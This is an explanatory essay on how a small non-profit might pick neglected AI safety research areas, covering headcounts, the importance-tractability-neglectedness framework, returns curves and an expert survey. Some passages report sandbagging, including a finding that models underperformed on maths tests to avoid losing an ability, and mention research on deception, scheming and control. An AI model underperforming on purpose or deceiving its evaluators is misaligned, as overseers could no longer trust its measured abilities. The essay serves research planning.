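# Choosing neglected AI safety research areas without duplicating other organisations' work

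## What makes an AI safety research area neglected?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Many organisations do it, so the value of any one project depends partly on what the others are doing. Suppose the director of a non-profit with ten research staff has to choose a research area, meaning a set of related problems that a team can take on, such as the safety of many AI agents acting together. Companies, government institutes, universities and other non-profits already work on most of the areas on her list. If she picks one where a company will reach the same result next spring, her team's work that year will add little. She could choose an area mainly because few others appear to work on it, which is called gap-based selection, but she may then find that others stayed away because nobody knows how to make progress there.

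AI safety covers harms ranging from criminals using AI to design weapons to AI systems pursuing goals nobody gave them. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, sorts the technical work by approach. Some researchers develop training methods that give a system safe goals. Some look for ways to supervise systems whose output people can no longer check unaided (scalable oversight). Others test what a system can and will do (evaluations), study its inner workings (interpretability), or build monitoring and containment that would hold even if the system were hostile (control). There is also non-technical work on standards, auditing, liability law and international agreements.

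*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew its safety papers from organisations of all four kinds, including the company Anthropic, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the UK AI Security Institute. Because the companies have the models, their staff can look inside an unreleased system, alter its training and run experiments at a scale few outsiders can afford. Outsiders often cannot learn even basic facts about the models. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column, says the companies typically refuse to share how they develop their models and what data they train them on. Companies also have to make money, and Qureshi (2026) argues in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* that this pushes them to build quickly without fully accounting for the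 risks they impose on everyone else.

Government institutes have public authority or may gain it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary evaluation of the most capable models and early access to them. A draft bill in Congress would go further by requiring developers to hire auditors licensed by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports both and casts doubt on whether the bill will pass.

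A non-profit has no product to ship and no minister to answer to, so it can start on a problem before other people agree that there is one. GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, says in its annual report for 2025 that its founders began ten years earlier with a premise that was "speculative at the time".

Universities can support long-term research because professors stay for decades and train students. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 online essay, adds that universities have far more senior researchers than dedicated safety groups, more influence on policy, and access to government-scale funding. It also concedes that academics face heavy paperwork and pressure to publish fast, which limits how much long-term work they can do in practice.

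These differences matter to the director's choice even if another organisation could do everything better than her team. A company might run a better survey of auditing rules, but its researchers would have to set aside experiments that only they can run on unreleased models. Her team has a comparative advantage in the survey because it would give up less by doing it.

### Three meanings of "neglected"

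People use "neglected" in three senses and often switch between them without noticing. The plainest is that an area receives few resources, whether people, money or computing. This is the opposite of crowdedness, and one can in principle measure it by counting. The second is that an area receives less than it should, whatever the absolute amount, for which "undervalued" is a better word. The third is that other people care less about the results than the person choosing the area does.

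A research area can be undervalued even when many people work on it, and interpretability may be an example. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) classifies every paper accepted since 2019 at the three main machine-learning conferences. It counts 657 interpretability papers among 2,328 on safety, more than in any other safety area. Yet a director who thinks that only examining a model's internals could expose a system that hides its goals may reasonably hold that 657 is far too few. She can hold this view without thinking that others care less about the results, because companies may want them just as much but lack people who can do the work.

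AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, is the reverse case. It has two papers in the same count and is neglected by any measure of resources. Whether it is also undervalued depends on how much weight one gives those interests, and a director who gives them none will think two papers are plenty.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, Bengio said that using AI to build monopolies or entrench politicians gets less attention than it deserves. Refuting him would take an argument about how much the problem matters and how much good further work would do. A count of the people working on the problem could not refute him, because his claim is about how much attention it deserves.

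### Terms for overlapping work

Suppose the director chooses to develop tests for sandbagging, which is when a model performs worse than it can, for instance because a high score might bring restrictions. Duplication is work that adds little because another group has done it or soon will. Her team would be duplicating work if it spent a year on a sandbagging test and a company published an equivalent one a month before hers was ready. Replication is repeating work deliberately to check its result. Her team would be replicating if it reran an experiment, described by 80,000 Hours, in which Apollo Research found that some models did worse on maths tests when they had reason to think a good score would trigger the removal of the ability. The same experiment can be duplication or replication, depending on whether anyone can still learn something from the second run.

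Free-riding means holding back a contribution because someone else is expected to make it. For example, three non-profits all want a shared set of sandbagging tasks, but each waits for a government institute to write them. Displacement happens when one organisation's spending causes another to withdraw its own. For example, a foundation pays for the task set, so the institute spends the money it had set aside for the tasks on something else. Economists call displacement "crowding out", and donors call it "funging".

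Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with an organisation's contribution and what would have happened without it. If an organisation releases a sandbagging test six months before a company would have released the same one, it has contributed six months of earlier use, however good the test is. The equivalent measure for grants is additionality, the share of funded work that would not have happened without the funding. If a foundation funds ten sandbagging projects of equal size and four would have found money anyway, its additionality is 60 per cent. This figure is always an estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, and its accuracy depends on how much the estimator knows about other people's plans.

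### Does academic work count?

Even if "neglected" simply means having few resources, whether an area qualifies depends on whom you count. In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on how to make AI safe. In 2018, Seb Farquhar added up the field's spending and got $9.09 million, but he noted in a footnote that he had left out anyone who worked "for other reasons" on verification, auditing, transparency and similar topics.

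*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* disputes that footnote. It argues that the dedicated safety groups are small even compared with a single academic subfield, and that some ordinary AI research is also safety research on present systems. Work on robustness is an example, because a system that breaks under noisy input is both less useful and less safe. Some safety research on present systems will, it argues, carry over to the much more capable systems that worry the dedicated groups. It concludes that part of academic AI research is in effect safety research, and that even a small part is a lot because academia is so large.

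The essay turns this into a model. It puts the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000 and multiplies by a relevant share,

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL),

where C is the share of AI work that goes into making systems more capable, CS the share of that work which overlaps with short-term safety, S the share of AI work directly on short-term safety, and SL the share of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. Finally it applies a discount of 80 per cent, on the view that a unit of neighbouring academic work is worth a fifth of a unit of dedicated work.

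To illustrate with invented numbers, if there are 90,000 researchers and C is 80 per cent, CS 5 per cent, S 2 per cent and SL 10 per cent, the relevant share is 0.6 per cent, or 540 people, who count as 108 after the discount. That equals the 2017 estimate for the whole field. If SL is 1 per cent instead, the 108 falls to 11. Both terms contain SL, so the result is proportional to SL, which is the quantity people disagree about most. The essay gives a very wide confidence interval and acknowledges that if short-term and long-term safety were two separate kinds of problem, the relevance of academic work would be close to zero.

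Critics in the discussion under the essay disputed that point. One thought that the core problems probably need focused attention and that people working on something else will seldom solve them. He guessed that the dedicated groups were doing about 70 per cent of the work, weighted by value. He also cited the essay's own evidence, noting that it listed nine relevant academic contributions from about two decades, then named two from the dedicated groups in a single year that seemed more significant than any of the nine. The author replied that the nine were just the examples he had at hand. Another critic objected that, by the same reasoning, animal welfare would not be neglected, because many academics study animals.

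The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A critic who credits the dedicated groups with 70 per cent of the value still credits everyone else with 30 per cent, which is too much to leave out of a count. But giving every robustness researcher the same weight as a full-time alignment researcher would be an even larger error. It makes sense for a director to decide how much outside work to count area by area. Companies that sell AI products have their own reasons to make them robust, so she should expect plenty of outside work on robustness, and much less on a problem that arises only once a system can deceive its overseers.

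One workable way to measure neglectedness is to count only the people who work on a problem deliberately, and to account for outside help under tractability, meaning how much progress a given proportional increase in resources would bring. Where most of the useful work comes from outside, doubling the dedicated staff speeds up progress less, so tractability is lower. This gives roughly the same ranking as counting everyone, provided that whoever ranks the areas treats them all the same way.

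Since 2020, many more researchers outside the dedicated safety groups have begun publishing safety work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found that safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of accepted papers at the three conferences in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers ten conferences, found a similar rise, from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. A known safety organisation or funder was behind five of the nine safety papers in 2019, and 150 of the 954 that could be checked in 2026. The search missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, far too few to change this pattern. So the essay was right that the wider research community would come to publish more safety work than the dedicated groups. It is still unclear whether those papers address the hardest problems, because *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* does not score papers for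 relevance to catastrophic risk. It says that language models judge this badly and that human judges can contradict one another.

Broader definitions of AI safety give much larger paper counts. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research data project at Georgetown University, notes in *How we define AI safety tools* that the field has no widely accepted standard for what to include. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a "very broad definition" and reports about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, while the three-conference count has 215 papers for 2019 to 2023. Much of that gap exists because ETO covers far more venues, but the definition matters too. Including AI ethics would by itself roughly double a count. Of the 6,442 papers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), 2,874 used only safety vocabulary, 2,959 used only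 ethics vocabulary, and 609 used a mixture.

Where the boundary of AI safety is drawn also changes which organisations appear most active. In ETO's *AI safety*, the organisations with the most articles are Carnegie Mellon University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the conference count, the groups that led the most safety papers are MATS (a training fellowship for safety researchers), the Montreal institute Mila, and Google DeepMind. A director deciding whose plans to ask about would get a quite different list from each source.

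### The size of the field today

The most detailed recent headcount is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). It estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents work in AI safety, with 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. Its author listed organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he calls an intuitive guess for each. His earlier count for 2022 was 400. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, also estimated about 400.

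The count is probably too low. One reader noticed that the author's figures for past years keep rising as he finds groups he had missed, and calculated that, if this pattern holds, the current total could be short by 50 to 100 per cent. Another reader, commenting on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* on a second forum, thought dozens of organisations were missing. Qureshi adds that the count includes only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, and estimates that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks.

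Safety staff at AI companies are the hardest to count. For the column in Mint, the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It used a broad definition that included temporary fellows and people who work on users' mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low but declined to supply a better one. Anthropic objected that all its key teams do safety work, which may be true but is impossible to check from outside.

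At least 1,100 people probably work on AI safety full time, and the true figure may be two or three times as high. This uncertainty matters less than it seems for the director with ten staff. Her team would add 1 per cent or less to the field on any of these estimates, but it would add 50 per cent to an area where twenty people work now.

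## Does extra work do more good where fewer people are working?

Adding 50 per cent to the staff of a small research area does not necessarily do more good than adding 1 per cent to the whole field, because the small area might matter little, or its problems might be so hard that even twice the staff would make no progress. The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework is the usual way to weigh these factors against headcount. According to the reference page *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grant-making project that became the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted the framework for its career advice.

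### The three factors

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* starts from marginal value, the good done by one more unit of resources, and splits it into three ratios:

good done / extra unit = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra unit)

The ratios on the right-hand side are, from left to right, importance, tractability and neglectedness. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once as a numerator and once as a denominator, so they cancel, which leaves good done per extra unit.

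Suppose solving the whole problem of sandbagging would be worth 1,000 points on some scale, or 10 points for each per cent solved. Suppose also that 50 researchers work on it, so adding one is a 2 per cent increase. If each 1 per cent increase in staff solves another 0.1 per cent of the problem, the extra researcher is worth 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 points. If 200 researchers already worked on it, adding one would be an increase of only 0.5 per cent, worth half a point.

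Because the units cancel, anyone who knows all three factors exactly already knows the answer and doesn't need the framework. Oesterheld (2017) makes this point in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, noting that under idealised definitions the product equals expected value and the factors stop being rules of thumb. Splitting the question up is useful in practice because the parts can be easier to estimate than the whole. The director of the ten-person non-profit may have no idea what one more researcher is worth, yet she may have a rough view of how bad the problem is, how many people work on it, and whether twice as many would solve a tenth of it or a thousandth. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, 80,000 Hours also now assesses tractability by the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would solve, instead of using a qualitative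 score.

To compare very different problems, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores instead of multiplying. A problem with 10 full-time staff gets 10 points for neglectedness, one with 100 gets 8 and one with 1,000 gets 6. For tractability, a problem gets 6 points if doubling the effort would solve 10 per cent of it and 4 if doubling would solve 1 per cent. So if two areas matter equally, one with 10 staff where doubling the effort would solve 1 per cent of the problem (10 + 4) ties with one with 100 staff where doubling would solve 10 per cent (8 + 6).

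The method goes wrong easily. A director who marks an area down on tractability because "everyone is already on it", and then marks it down again for its headcount, counts the same people twice. How she divides areas can also mislead her. If she splits an area with 100 researchers into ten topics, each topic has about ten people and looks ten times as neglected. Each topic is also worth about a tenth as much, so the value of extra work stays the same, but she will overestimate it if she counts the people in the narrow topic and the benefits of solving the broad one. An area with nobody in it has infinite neglectedness on this definition. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a thorough search has shown otherwise. This makes sense for problems the size of malaria, but a narrow topic in AI safety may well have nobody working on it.

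### Logarithmic returns

Nothing in the three ratios makes a neglected area better by itself. The extra researcher is a larger percentage increase there, but each percentage increase might also solve less of the problem. What favours neglected areas is a further assumption, that returns diminish. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so whoever comes later has worse ones to choose from. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically. If V is the value produced in an area and R the number of researchers, then

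V = k ln R,

where k measures how much the area gains from any given proportional increase in staff, and so combines importance with tractability. Each doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69k, whether it takes the area from 5 people to 10 or from 500 to 1,000. The marginal value of one more researcher is the slope of this curve:

dV/dR = k/R.

Suppose area A has k = 10 and 100 researchers, so one more researcher adds 10/100 = 0.1. Area B has k = 1 and 5 researchers, so one more adds 1/5 = 0.2. A gains ten times as much as B from the same percentage increase in researchers, but it already has twenty times as many, so an extra researcher does twice as much good in B.

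That two-to-one advantage applies to one extra researcher, but the director has ten. Sending all ten to B would increase its staff from 5 to 15 and add ln 3, or 1.10. Sending them to A would add 10 × ln 1.1, or 0.95. B's advantage shrinks to about 15 per cent because her own team crowds the area. Once five of her staff have joined B, it has ten people, and the sixth would do as much good in A. If dividing the team didn't reduce its output, putting five people in each area would produce 1.18, more than putting all ten in either. Real teams usually lose some output when they divide, so she might still send everyone to B, but its advantage is far smaller than the headcounts suggest.

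The curve need not have this shape. Oesterheld argues that returns curves differ in both scale and shape, which makes it hard to infer the value of further work from headcount. Suppose the formula is instead V = k ln(1 + R/s), where s is the number of people an area can absorb before they start to use up its best opportunities. Marginal value is then k/(R + s). With s = 200, which might suit a broad area with many separate questions, going from 10 researchers to 100 lowers marginal value by 30 per cent, compared with 90 per cent on the simpler formula. A tenfold difference in headcount may therefore change marginal value a great deal or fairly little, and nobody has measured s for any area of AI safety.

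### If others have already chosen well

The main objection to choosing research areas because few people work on them comes from *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?*, a 2018 post by a writer using the name sbehmer. The writer accepts that returns diminish but points out that other people know this too.

Suppose researchers choosing where to work share the director's values and know what k is in each area. An extra person adds 0.2 in B and 0.1 in A, so newcomers go to B until it has ten researchers. An extra person there then adds 1/10 = 0.1, the same as in A. B is still ten times as neglected as A, but the director now gains nothing by choosing it over A. Suppose there is also an area C, where even the first researcher would add only 0.05. Nobody goes there, so C is the most neglected of the three and also the worst. Once empty areas are included in the comparison, neglect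 becomes a sign of low marginal value.

Of course, nobody allocates research this well. sbehmer therefore builds a model in which other people are only partly informed. The impact of area i is

Impact = (PIT + u) ln r,

where r is the resources that others put in, PIT is its importance and tractability as the person choosing perceives them, and u is the part of its true importance and tractability that this person cannot see. Writing neglectedness as n = 1/r, the marginal impact is (PIT + u) × n, and the best available estimate of it is

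expected marginal impact = (PIT + E[u | n, PIT]) × n.

The term E[u | n, PIT] is the expected value of the unseen part, given how the area looks and how neglected it is. If others choose areas for reasons unrelated to u, neglect is not evidence about u, and the term is zero. Expected marginal impact is then PIT × n, so for a given PIT, an area that is twice as neglected has twice the expected impact. But if others can see some of what the director cannot, they will have put fewer people where u is low. Neglect is then evidence that u is low, and expected impact rises less than proportionally with neglect. If the others are rational, fully informed and share her values, it does not rise at all.

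For example, suppose the director thinks that two areas are equally promising, with a PIT of 10 each. The first has 100 researchers and the second has 50, so their marginal values appear to be 0.1 and 0.2. But if several company teams had tried the second area, made little progress and never published that, its true PIT might be 5. Its marginal value would then also be 0.1, and it would have looked better only because she didn't know about the teams' results. If its true PIT were 7, its marginal value would be 0.14, which is still higher than the first area's, but by less than she thought.

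Users of the three-factor framework can accept this objection and still keep the framework, but they have to make the correction in tractability because neglectedness is only a count. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, they should expect doubling the staff to achieve less in a neglected area than in a popular one. sbehmer noted that 80,000 Hours gave nearly the same tractability score to every problem on its list, which amounts to assuming that other people's choices carry almost no information.

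What matters most is how much can be learned from other people's decisions not to work on an area, and this varies. One commenter under the post argued that a share is cheap because many experts have looked at it, whereas a project may be unfunded because hardly anyone has. sbehmer accepted that neglect is a good sign when one can be confident that others know nothing extra, but doubted that this is common, since many of the causes on 80,000 Hours' list are well known and plenty of clever people have thought about them. AI safety has cases of both kinds. If non-profits and their funders have discussed an idea for years and few of them work on it, they probably have a reason. A problem that appeared with last year's models may be too new for anyone to have judged it.

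People also move more slowly than money. Feng, in a more recent post on the same forum, notes that funders can redirect capital quickly, while skills vary from person to person and take time to develop, so mismatches between supply and demand last longer. Even if everyone agreed that B was the better area, B might take years to reach ten researchers, and the simple formula would be right about B until then.

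### Areas that others skip for unrelated reasons

A director can make better use of an area's neglect if she has some idea of what caused it. Neglect is most useful to her when the cause is that other people want different things. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) argues that if you care about a result K times as much as society at large does, you should expect work towards it to be K times as effective as other work, all else equal. In the example of A and B, others have spread themselves until an extra researcher adds 0.1 in either area, by their own standards. If the director agrees with them about A but values B's results three times as much as they do, an extra researcher in B is worth 0.3 to her, even if nobody has made a mistake.

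sbehmer adds this to the model as a "value conflict" test. Let ΔV be the difference between the value others place on an area and the value the chooser places on it. Neglectedness is then

n = f(ΔV) + v,

where f(ΔV) is the neglect that the difference in values predicts and v is everything else that affects how many people work there. What others secretly know about the area's prospects is in v. If the difference in values has nothing to do with those prospects, an area that is twice as neglected on the predicted figure is once again twice as good a choice. The full advantage of neglect returns, because the chooser is relying only on the part of it that carries no bad news.

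In principle, one could estimate f from data on how much others value each area and how many people work there. The estimate would be rough, because AI safety has perhaps a few dozen areas and there is no survey of what each organisation values. The test is more useful as an informal check. Before counting an empty area as an opportunity, the director can ask whether she would have predicted that it was empty from what others want, without knowing anything about its prospects.

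AI welfare, with its two papers in the conference count, shows how the test can mislead. Companies gain little from finding that their products have interests, and many researchers doubt that they do, so a director who gives those interests real weight would have predicted the gap. But some researchers may also stay away because they see no way to find out whether a system has interests at all. In that case the difference in values and the bad news about tractability come together, the assumption behind the test fails, and she should trust the gap less. 80,000 Hours gives a similar warning about research on the causes of ageing, which is a huge problem with few people on it, partly because many scientists think it very hard to solve. (A later section takes up the other reasons why valuable areas stay empty.)

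### When returns increase

In some areas the first few researchers add the least, contrary to the assumption so far that each adds less than the one before. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, describes finding several animal welfare issues on which seemingly nobody worked, including baitfish and rodents fed to pet snakes. He first saw this neglect as an advantage, but later decided it was also a disadvantage because starting work on a new cause requires groundwork. In AI safety, the first team to study how hundreds of AI agents behave together might have to build a simulated environment and agree on measurements before it could run one informative experiment, while the tenth team could download both.

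Feng names three sources of increasing returns: some work has large fixed costs, some becomes more valuable as others adopt it (as a technical standard does), and people get better with practice. He argues that in most real cases returns follow an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end. Returns diminish from the beginning only when each piece of work is separate from the rest. Bed nets against malaria are an example, since one family's net works whether or not anyone else has one.

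His main example is solar power. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025, most of it into solar, which still supplies only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity. He thinks solar is just entering the steep part of its curve, and that a donor who avoids it because it is crowded will miss some of the largest gains. The falling cost of solar panels shows that past investment made later investment more productive. But the donor needs to know whether an extra million, on top of hundreds of billions, would achieve more in solar than in a less popular technology such as geothermal, and the falling cost does not show that it would.

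Politics has sharper thresholds. If a law needs 51 votes out of 100, only the fifty-first supporter changes the outcome. Broi's philosophy paper *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* criticises the habit of assuming diminishing returns and "low-hanging fruit", and he brought up parliamentary campaigns in the comments under the 2018 post. The example is strongest when everyone knows how the votes stand. Campaigners usually do not, so each extra vote has some chance of being decisive. That chance is greatest when the count looks close, but it is low at the very start of a hopeless campaign, which is also when the campaign looks most neglected.

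Other work is useful only when several separate parts are all finished. Suppose that a regulator can act on sandbagging only if someone finds a way to detect it, someone builds a test that a company's engineers can run, and someone persuades the companies to accept the result. If the chances of success are independent, the chance of overall success is the product of the three. Say that the first two parts each have a 90 per cent chance and the third, which nobody has taken on, has 10 per cent. Raising the third to 20 per cent adds 8.1 percentage points to the chance of overall success, while raising the first from 90 to 100 per cent adds only 0.9, so the neglected part is by far the best choice. But this is true only because other people are likely to finish the rest. If the first two parts also had a 10 per cent chance, raising the third from 10 to 20 per cent would add only 0.1 percentage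 points.

Economists have reason to expect diminishing returns in competitive markets, sbehmer explains, because a firm that gets more efficient as it grows will cut its prices, take customers from its rivals and keep growing until the advantage runs out. Where many firms survive, they have presumably all reached that point. Charities and research areas grow this way only if donors notice that an area would do much better at twice the size and pay for the expansion. Few donors could find this out, and fewer would act on it, so an area can stay small for years while its returns are still increasing.

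80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales within a problem, though it is unsure even of this, because the first people to look at a problem also learn whether it is worth pursuing. It thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problems. This is a reasonable defence when comparing malaria with climate change, but a director choosing among AI safety areas with five or twenty people in each is working at the scale where 80,000 Hours is unsure. *ITN framework* reports that William MacAskill and two co-authors replaced neglectedness with "leverage" in the supplementary materials to his 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*. Leverage means how the work already under way changes the cost-effectiveness of further work. It can go up or down as an area grows, so it also covers areas where returns are constant or increasing.

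In an area with a threshold, the director should consider whether her ten people can pass it, alone or with others who would follow. If an area needs eight people working on shared tools before anyone gets results, a single researcher who moves there will probably waste the year, and so will a team of five that nobody joins. Her team of ten could finish the tools and have two people left to use them. Entering an empty area may also draw in others. Although Feng criticises neglectedness, he accepts that funding a little-known area can attract other donors, much more than funding a well-known one would.

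### Does research have diminishing returns?

A commenter under the 2018 post answered it with a list of reasons to expect diminishing returns. One applies to problems of unknown difficulty. If a problem is as likely to need between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 100 and 1,000, each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the chance of solving it, which gives exactly the logarithmic curve. Another is that research and development shows diminishing returns across many fields of science and technology, and much of the work the commenter cared about was research.

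sbehmer replied that the evidence measured the wrong thing. The paper behind the claim found that it takes more and more researchers to double output. It did not find that it takes more researchers to raise output by a fixed amount. Its best-known case is the number of transistors on a computer chip. Doubling that number took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but a chip then had about a millionth as many transistors. By sbehmer's calculation, each researcher was adding 58,000 times as many transistors a year as in the 1970s. Someone who wants to do good, sbehmer argued, should care about the amount, such as how many lives a treatment saves, and not about the percentage.

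The reply is correct about the paper but applies less well to AI safety than to computer chips. The number of transistors can grow a millionfold, whereas the benefit from reducing the risk of a catastrophe is limited because the risk cannot fall below zero, as the commenter pointed out about extinction. Returns must therefore diminish eventually, but it is unclear whether they have already started to do so in a given area.

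Historical figures cannot settle this for either side, because they compare researchers in different decades. A chip designer in 2015 produced more than one in 1975 partly because she had better tools and knowledge from forty years of earlier work. The director wants to know what the twenty-first person adds when twenty others are working on the same area this year. A field can become more productive every decade while each additional person in any one year adds less than the last. The commenter also cited good experience with choosing neglected causes. sbehmer agreed this experience would be very important evidence and asked for details.

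### Asking experts what is worth doing

The number of people working in an area is a poor guide to its worth, but one can try to judge worth separately. For *Expert Survey*, the largest attempt to do this for AI safety, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 technical research areas in 20 categories. They drew up the list from recent reviews of the field and about 15 consultations, then invited 515 researchers, mostly people who had written key papers in those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them replied, about one in ten. Roughly half were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry or at non-profits. Respondents rated only areas they knew, producing 546 assessments, about five per area.

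Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage). The tractability statement was that about $10 million in additional funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25, and left out 29 areas with too few ratings. The table shows the top eight areas, followed by two that scored high on importance but low on tractability.

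| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
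| Testing for cyber-attack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or previously unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

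Practical testing and monitoring ranked well, and every area in the multi-agent category came in the top 30. Theoretical work on why deep learning succeeds clustered near the bottom. Experts think that solving the security problems at the bottom of the table matters a great deal, but that $10 million would not get far. This is consistent with a threshold below which extra funding achieves little. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these areas need larger programmes lasting several years.

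The tractability statement is about adding a fixed sum to existing work, while tractability in the three-factor framework is about a percentage increase. A respondent who thought an area already had all the people it could use should have given it a low mark. The promise score therefore already accounts for crowding, and a director who multiplied it by neglectedness would count crowding twice.

Organisations were already working in several of the highest-ranked areas. O'Brien and colleagues note that METR, Apollo Research, Scale AI, the leading AI companies and the US and UK government institutes were already researching tests for dangerous abilities, but conclude that the work was still underfunded for its importance. In the terms used earlier, it was undervalued but not especially neglected, so a director who looked only for gaps would have missed it.

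The survey's ranking is fragile. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, the area would have dropped to third place. Agreement scores also compress differences in value. The first area scores about 16 per cent higher than the eighth, but the real difference could be tenfold or zero. Two of the fifteen areas listed as most promising score below the survey's minimum of 4 for tractability.

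Bias is a greater worry than the small sample. Most of the experts were rating fields they had chosen to work in, and because they replied anonymously, nobody could check whether they favoured their own. People who had tried an area and left disappointed were less likely to be asked. So although 52 of the 53 experts found at least one area both important and tractable, this is weak evidence that there is plenty of good work to do. The answers are also more than eighteen months old, and O'Brien and colleagues say that new problems, such as those raised by reasoning models, had appeared since the survey closed.

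The sixth area in the table, detecting hidden abilities, is the one a director could rely on most. It had sixteen raters, more than any other area, and it includes sandbagging. It also does fairly well on the value conflict test. O'Brien and colleagues observe that developers can have an incentive to understate what a model can do to meet regulatory standards, so the major companies may invest too little in finding out, for a reason unrelated to whether the research would succeed. They add that some companies, including Anthropic, have worked on it anyway.

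## How can an organisation tell what others are doing and will do?

The director of the ten-person non-profit needs to know who is working on tests for hidden abilities and who is likely to start, so that she doesn't spend a year on a test that a company is about to publish. She can learn about current work from counts of papers and staff, but she has to infer future work from what other organisations want, what they can do and what they have announced.

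### Counting papers and people

Measuring coverage means choosing a list of areas, collecting papers or staff names, assigning each one to an area, and comparing the shares. *Whose Safety?* did this for 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else. In a second pass, it dropped papers in which safety was only a side note and placed each of the remaining 2,182 in one of 19 areas.

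Three areas account for 72 per cent of these papers. Interpretability has 761, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) has 422, and alignment training has 398. Multi-agent safety has only 19, tests for dangerous abilities have 11, and control has 2. Three papers concern model organisms, which are AI models that researchers build to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour.

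As a check, a second language model repeated the work on a sample. The two models agreed in 85 per cent of cases on whether safety was central enough for a paper to count. Most papers passed this test, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers then read the 34 disputed papers and agreed with the first model on 29. The large totals are probably good enough for ranking areas, but a total of 2 or 3 could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

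As with the broader counts described earlier, the definition of safety can change the result even more. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for keywords at several of the same conferences and classed about 12 per cent of 2025 papers as safety, nearly twice the share in *Whose Safety?*. They count discrimination, hate speech and factual accuracy as safety, most of which *Whose Safety?* files under ethics or leaves out. The director can therefore compare areas within one count, but not across counts.

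In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI research at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. They collected 9,439 papers with authors at these institutions from January 2020 to March 2025, and used a language model to help identify 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. They divided the credit for joint work, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On this basis, safety and reliability made up about 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and largely left research on bias to academics.

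Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to what happens once a product is in use, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers matched. About 6 company papers and 16 university papers dealt with how AI systems influence people's behaviour, and none covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots. These figures depend heavily on the search terms. For example, the medical terms included "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could have missed a paper that mentioned only patients.

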